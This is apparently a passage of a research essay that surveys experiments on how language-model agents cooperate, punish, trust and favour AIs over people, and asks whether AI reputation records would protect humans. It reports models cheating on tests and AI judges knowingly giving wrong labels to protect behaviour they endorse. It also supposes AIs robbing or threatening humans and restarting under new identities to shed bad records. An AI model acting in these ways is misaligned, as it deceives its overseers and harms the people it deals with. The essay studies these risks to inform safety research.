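Humans also impose the penalties. A customer can switch to another model, and a regulator can fine a developer or restrict its product. A model's standing therefore depends on what people think of it, and the developer bears the loss if that standing falls. The developer can then release a new model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's tests, far fewer than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It is unclear whether a peer should treat the two models as one agent with a mixed record or as two agents.

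An independent AI with a bad record might exploit this uncertainty by copying its goals into a new system and presenting that system as a newcomer. Chishti and colleagues suggest requiring larger deposits from agents without a history or restricting their early work. To deter this kind of restart, these measures would have to disadvantage an agent more than a bad reputation does, and they would also burden honest newcomers.

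### What would remain if AIs kept the records

AIs that no longer depended on human customers would still have reason to check whether their peers kept promises to other AIs, but less reason to pay for records of how those peers treated humans. New entries of this second kind might then stop, even if a permanent ledger preserved the old ones.

Some AIs might want this information because they feared becoming weaker, but each would prefer someone else to collect it. Suppose it is worth 2 units to each of ten AIs, and gathering it takes resources worth 5 units. The information would be worth 20 units to the group, yet none of them would gather it alone. They could pool their resources, or a competitor might gather the information to take the accused AI's customers, as long as those customers cared how that AI treated humans.

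AI systems could hardly rely on one another's confessions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in tests by the AI Security Institute. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

AI judges may be unreliable too. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes case studies in which judges based on Claude knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86 per cent of the time when the right label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. AIs that approved of taking human property might similarly leave instances of it out of their records. Choosing verifiers at random would not help if they all approved.

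Even an accurate record might encourage the conduct it was meant to deter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. These agents could see how to cheat, so a record that gave only the culprit's name would teach them less. But an AI that read that a peer had robbed humans and kept all its partners might well conclude that it could do the same.

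Humans could keep reporting harm themselves, as users of AI agents do now. Other AIs would have to decide whether to believe them, since some might lie out of resentment or because a rival AI had paid them. An AI might also threaten people to keep them quiet.

Some betrayals would be hard to hide from AIs on the same planet, even without a formal record. An AI with its own satellites could see that a peer had emptied a city or surrounded a power station. It would have much more trouble noticing that a peer had persuaded millions of people to sign over their savings, because the transfers would look like ordinary business from outside.

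## Experiments on how current models judge AIs and people

A record of how an AI treated people would protect people only if other AIs acted on it. Researchers have begun to study how today's language models treat partners with good and bad records, usually by having the models play simple games for points or imaginary money. Other experiments test whether models favour AIs over people, a bias that might lead them to overlook what another AI had done to humans.

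### Giving to strangers with a record

In a donor game, an agent decides how much to give to a partner it will never meet again. The gift is worth more to the partner than it costs the giver, so everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent saves money by refusing. A selfish agent has reason to give only if later partners will know what it gave and treat it accordingly.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play this game, with all agents in a group running on the same model. Each agent started with 10 units, and a partner received twice what the donor gave. Before giving, the donor saw what share of its resources the partner had given in the previous round, and to whom. It also saw what that recipient had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new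 agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. On average, only the groups running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, and two of those five groups did not. In the first generation, agents in the three groups that became more cooperative gave between 50 and 54 per cent of their resources, while agents in the other two gave 44 and 47 per cent. Groups running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous.

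The agents used the record in their strategies. One Claude agent in the tenth generation based its gifts mainly on what its partner had last given, but also gave some weight to what the partner's earlier recipient had given. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to a single round, cooperation weakened among the Claude agents and disappeared among the Gemini ones. An agent that knows whom its partner dealt with can excuse the partner for refusing to help a miser. AIs that considered the victim in this way might also excuse another AI for robbing a human.

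Donors in that experiment received an accurate record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead let agents learn about one another from public messages written by earlier recipients. Without messages, six of the eight models tested never gave anything, while GPT-4o Mini gave 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With messages, the models gave between 60 and 100 per cent of the time.

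A short calculation explains why messages help. The agents take turns giving and receiving. Suppose giving costs *c*, receiving help is worth *b*, and an agent values the next round at γ times the present one. If donors help only those who have always given, a refusal saves *c* now but forfeits help worth γ*b* in the next round. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

γ*b* ≥ *c*.

If the giver loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 5, an agent should give as long as it values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. The models mostly followed this logic, especially those built to reason step by step, which generally gave more when the future counted for more. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with messages. Similarly, Assadi's AIs would have no reason to spare their predecessors if they knew which generation would be the last.

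Zhu and colleagues also added agents that tried to exploit the system. One never gave anything, and the others gradually stopped helping it. In another test, two conspirators refused to give, praised each other and slandered everyone else. In most cases the honest agents still did better than the conspirators, because they compared the messages with their own experience. This safeguard could work against humans. If an AI robbed only humans and dealt fairly with other AIs, the other AIs' own experience would seem to contradict the humans' complaints.

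Reputation worked less well in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study compared several ways of supporting cooperation in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, played by six models told to maximise their own points. On its scale, 0 per cent means that everyone betrays and 100 per cent that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game with no support | 7% |
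| New partners each round, with a record that includes the partners' own past partners | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a record of the partner's conduct only | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that set payments for each action | 80% |

The models did punish bad records. They betrayed a partner that had betrayed someone in the previous round 80 to 100 per cent of the time. But a good record earned a partner little, since models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. (Partners without a history appear only in the first round, so cooperation may simply have declined as the game went on.)

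Differences in design may explain why Zhu and colleagues got better results. They tested one model at a time and made the future almost as valuable as the present, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models and gave each game only an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Even so, Tewolde and colleagues prove that a long enough record could support full cooperation in their games, so the models failed to take advantage of it. The success of contracts gives some support to critics such as Yudkowsky, who expect AIs to rely on binding agreements instead of reputation. However, the games enforced these contracts automatically, and real AIs would have to find their own way to enforce them.

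### Learning from one's own dealings

An AI may react more strongly to a betrayal it has suffered itself. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that pitted models against standard strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. After each round, the match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending, depending on the tournament.

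Against an opponent that cooperates until it is betrayed and then never cooperates again, steady cooperation earns an average of 3/*e* points per match, where *e* is the chance that the match ends after each round. Steady betrayal earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + (1 − *e*)/*e* per match on average. Cooperation earns more when *e* is below 0.5, so a model that only maximized its points should cooperate with this opponent in the longer matches and betray it when the chance of ending was 75 per cent.

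The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against betrayal, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this put them at a serious disadvantage. In a final tournament that added Claude 3 Haiku, Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, Gemini won that tournament, Claude came a close second, and OpenAI's model came last. In 94 per cent of its decisions, Gemini considered how many rounds might remain, compared with 76 per cent for OpenAI's models.

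The models saw only their history with the current opponent, so the tournaments did not test reputation. But the results suggest that the same betrayal could hurt an AI a great deal with one peer and very little with another.

Newer models also differ by company. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write complete strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, using three styles of prompt, and then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies started with equal shares, cooperative ones won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. But when two-thirds of the population started out aggressive and a tenth of moves were accidental errors, aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with about 67 per cent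 expected by chance, so cooperation had lost most of its advantage. As in Vallinder and Hughes' groups, the outcome depended heavily on how the agents behaved at the start.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how much of a limited budget an agent uses to check its partner. The four more capable models cut their checks on a reliable partner by about 60 to 85 per cent, while smaller models showed little or no such trust. After a failure, the capable models checked more again. Two failures close together kept their checking high for far longer than two spread apart. If AIs reacted the same way to harm done to humans, an AI that robbed people little by little might lose less trust than one that took everything at once.

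### Conduct toward someone else

Donor games only partly test whether a reputation carries over from one kind of relationship to another, because the earlier recipients are agents like the observer and the agents always face the same choice.

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) came closer by repeating a human experiment with GPT-4o agents. The first agent, which had no stake in the outcome, watched a player refuse to share any of $10 with someone else. It could then pay $2 to reduce that player's winnings by $6. A second agent, which knew what the first had done, decided how much money to entrust to it. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first agent chose how much to return.

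People in the original experiment had trusted those who punished the selfish player more than those who did not. The GPT-4o agents at first did not distinguish significantly between the two, but when Cross and colleagues prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was, they sent 22 per cent more to the punishers. GPT-4o could treat conduct toward a third party as evidence of character, but did so only when prompted. Later models may not need the prompt. The agents were also playing human characters, and may have reasoned differently from an AI assessing another AI.

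Training text can also affect whom a model trusts. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about the people who use AI. One set of articles described most users as trying to help others, and another described most as exploiting others. Each copy then played a trust game in which it could send a partner up to $10.

Copies that had read about exploitative users sent an average of only $0.08 to a person who had exploited others in ten earlier exchanges, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. Copies that had read about helpful users sent the person $4.30. After ten fair exchanges, the more suspicious copies sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to someone described as an AI user. The effect of a partner's record therefore depended on the kind of partner and on what the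 model had learned about such partners.

Beliefs about users shifted even when articles about exploitation made up 1 per cent of the training text. This gives some support to Chakrabarti's hope that a letter could influence future AIs through their training data, although a single letter would make up a far smaller share. However, Kumar and colleagues varied who the partner was, but not whether its earlier victims were humans or AIs.

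### Whether models prefer AIs to people

The best-known evidence of favouritism concerns writing. For *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own versions. The same models then read one human and one AI description of each item and chose which of the two to recommend. To see whether the AI descriptions were simply better, Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants to choose without knowing who had written what.

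| Descriptions | AI writer | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The difference is very large for products and modest or absent for films. Only six people judged each type of description, so the human figures are rough. The models also often chose a description because it came first (or second). Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a model picks the first description because of its position in 80 per cent of cases, and picks the AI version in 90 per cent of the rest. It will choose the AI version in only 58 per cent of all cases, so the true preference may be stronger than the table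 suggests.

Models that prefer AI writing do not necessarily favor AIs themselves. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models which texts came from an AI, so they may not have been responding to authorship itself. A person who used an AI to write an advertisement would presumably benefit from the same preference.

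*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether each model had a special preference for its own writing. The estimated preference was only 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it may not exist. Yet all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time. A shared taste is more worrying than loyalty to one's own model would be, because it could lead rival AIs to favour one another, whereas an AI that favoured only its own kind would have no special reason to side with a rival against humans. Laurito and colleagues suggest that independent AI businesses might gradually come to deal mostly with other AIs, even if none of them set out to exclude people.

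Results may differ when the models know whom they are judging. In a 2026 replication, researchers found that models were more lenient toward colleagues with a stronger record of cooperation, and that their leniency did not differ significantly between AI and human colleagues. This is mildly reassuring about favouritism, but the record described how the colleague had worked with the model itself, not how it had treated others.

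### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have varied how an AI treated humans and then measured whether another AI trusted it less. Such an experiment would be easy to design. A model would have $10 and decide how much to entrust to an AI partner. The experimenters would triple that amount, and the partner would choose how much to return. Before deciding, the model would read a record of the partner's last ten deals. In one version, the partner dealt fairly eight times and twice kept everything a human had entrusted to it. In a second, those two betrayals were of AIs instead of humans. In a third, all ten deals were fair.

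Each version would have to use the same wording, the same amounts and victims who could not retaliate, so that only the kind of victim differed. The record would also have to label clearly who was human. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) uses such labels in a related experiment, where 64 agents allocate resources between their own group and another made up either of AIs or, supposedly, of humans.

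Suppose the model sends $8 to a partner with a clean record, $2 to one that betrayed AIs and $5 to one that betrayed humans. Betraying humans then costs the partner half as much trust as betraying AIs, since

(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5.

A ratio near 0 would support Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the farmer and the hens. A ratio near 1 would mean that a reputation for betraying humans carries over fully to dealings with AIs.

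The model might send less to punish the partner, even if it expected fair treatment. To check, the experimenters could repeat the game with a fixed rule for how much the model gets back. The partner could then no longer cheat the model, so a model that still sent less would be punishing the partner.

Varying the model's own power would also be useful, because in the earlier calculation with two types of AI, a betrayal of humans mattered only to an observer that might become weaker. The experiment could let the model fine a dishonest partner in half of the games and give it no defence in the others. If the calculation is right, a partner's betrayal of humans should reduce the model's trust much more when the model is defenceless.

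The later game would need real stakes, since losing imaginary dollars has no effect on a model. The $10 could stand for computing time that the model needs to finish a job, so that trusting the wrong partner would make it fail. The experimenters could also disguise the game as ordinary work, such as choosing a subcontractor, so that the model would be less likely to recognise a test.

The experiment could be inexpensive. One run of Vallinder and Hughes' game, with 12 Claude agents over ten generations, cost $10.21. If the amounts sent had a standard deviation of $3, about 140 games per version with one model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $1 difference between versions. But repeating the games would not show whether other models behaved the same way. Żatuchin found a similar limit in the data on AI writing, where adding models would make a study more sensitive than adding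 choices by the same models.

### Why later systems might behave differently

Current models learned from human writing, in which people often judge others by how they treat the weak. Developers then trained the models to be considerate toward people. A model that distrusted a partner for robbing humans might be repeating a human judgement or showing concern for the victims. A more independent AI with different values might do neither, so a positive result in the direct test would be only weak evidence of how such an AI would judge a partner.

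A negative result would be somewhat more informative. If models with this training ignored the betrayal of humans, it would be harder to believe that less humanlike systems would care about it. Those systems still might, because they would have property to lose and could be better at working out what a peer's conduct implied.

Habits that models picked up from human text may already be fading. When Tewolde and colleagues had models play games once, with no support for cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models nearly always defected. The reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested cooperated only when they gained from it, whereas some of the chat models were generous even when they had nothing to gain. Experiments on how models respond to incentives may therefore be a better guide to later systems than experiments on which writing models prefer.

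The games also leave out much of what independent AIs could do, such as examining one another's code, building a joint successor, or expelling a rival and dividing its property. Some of the games are also familiar to the models. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it appears so often in their training text.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the direct test on each new generation of models. If each generation lost less trust than the last in an AI that betrayed humans, but no less in an AI that betrayed other AIs, that would be an early warning that reputation was ceasing to protect humans.
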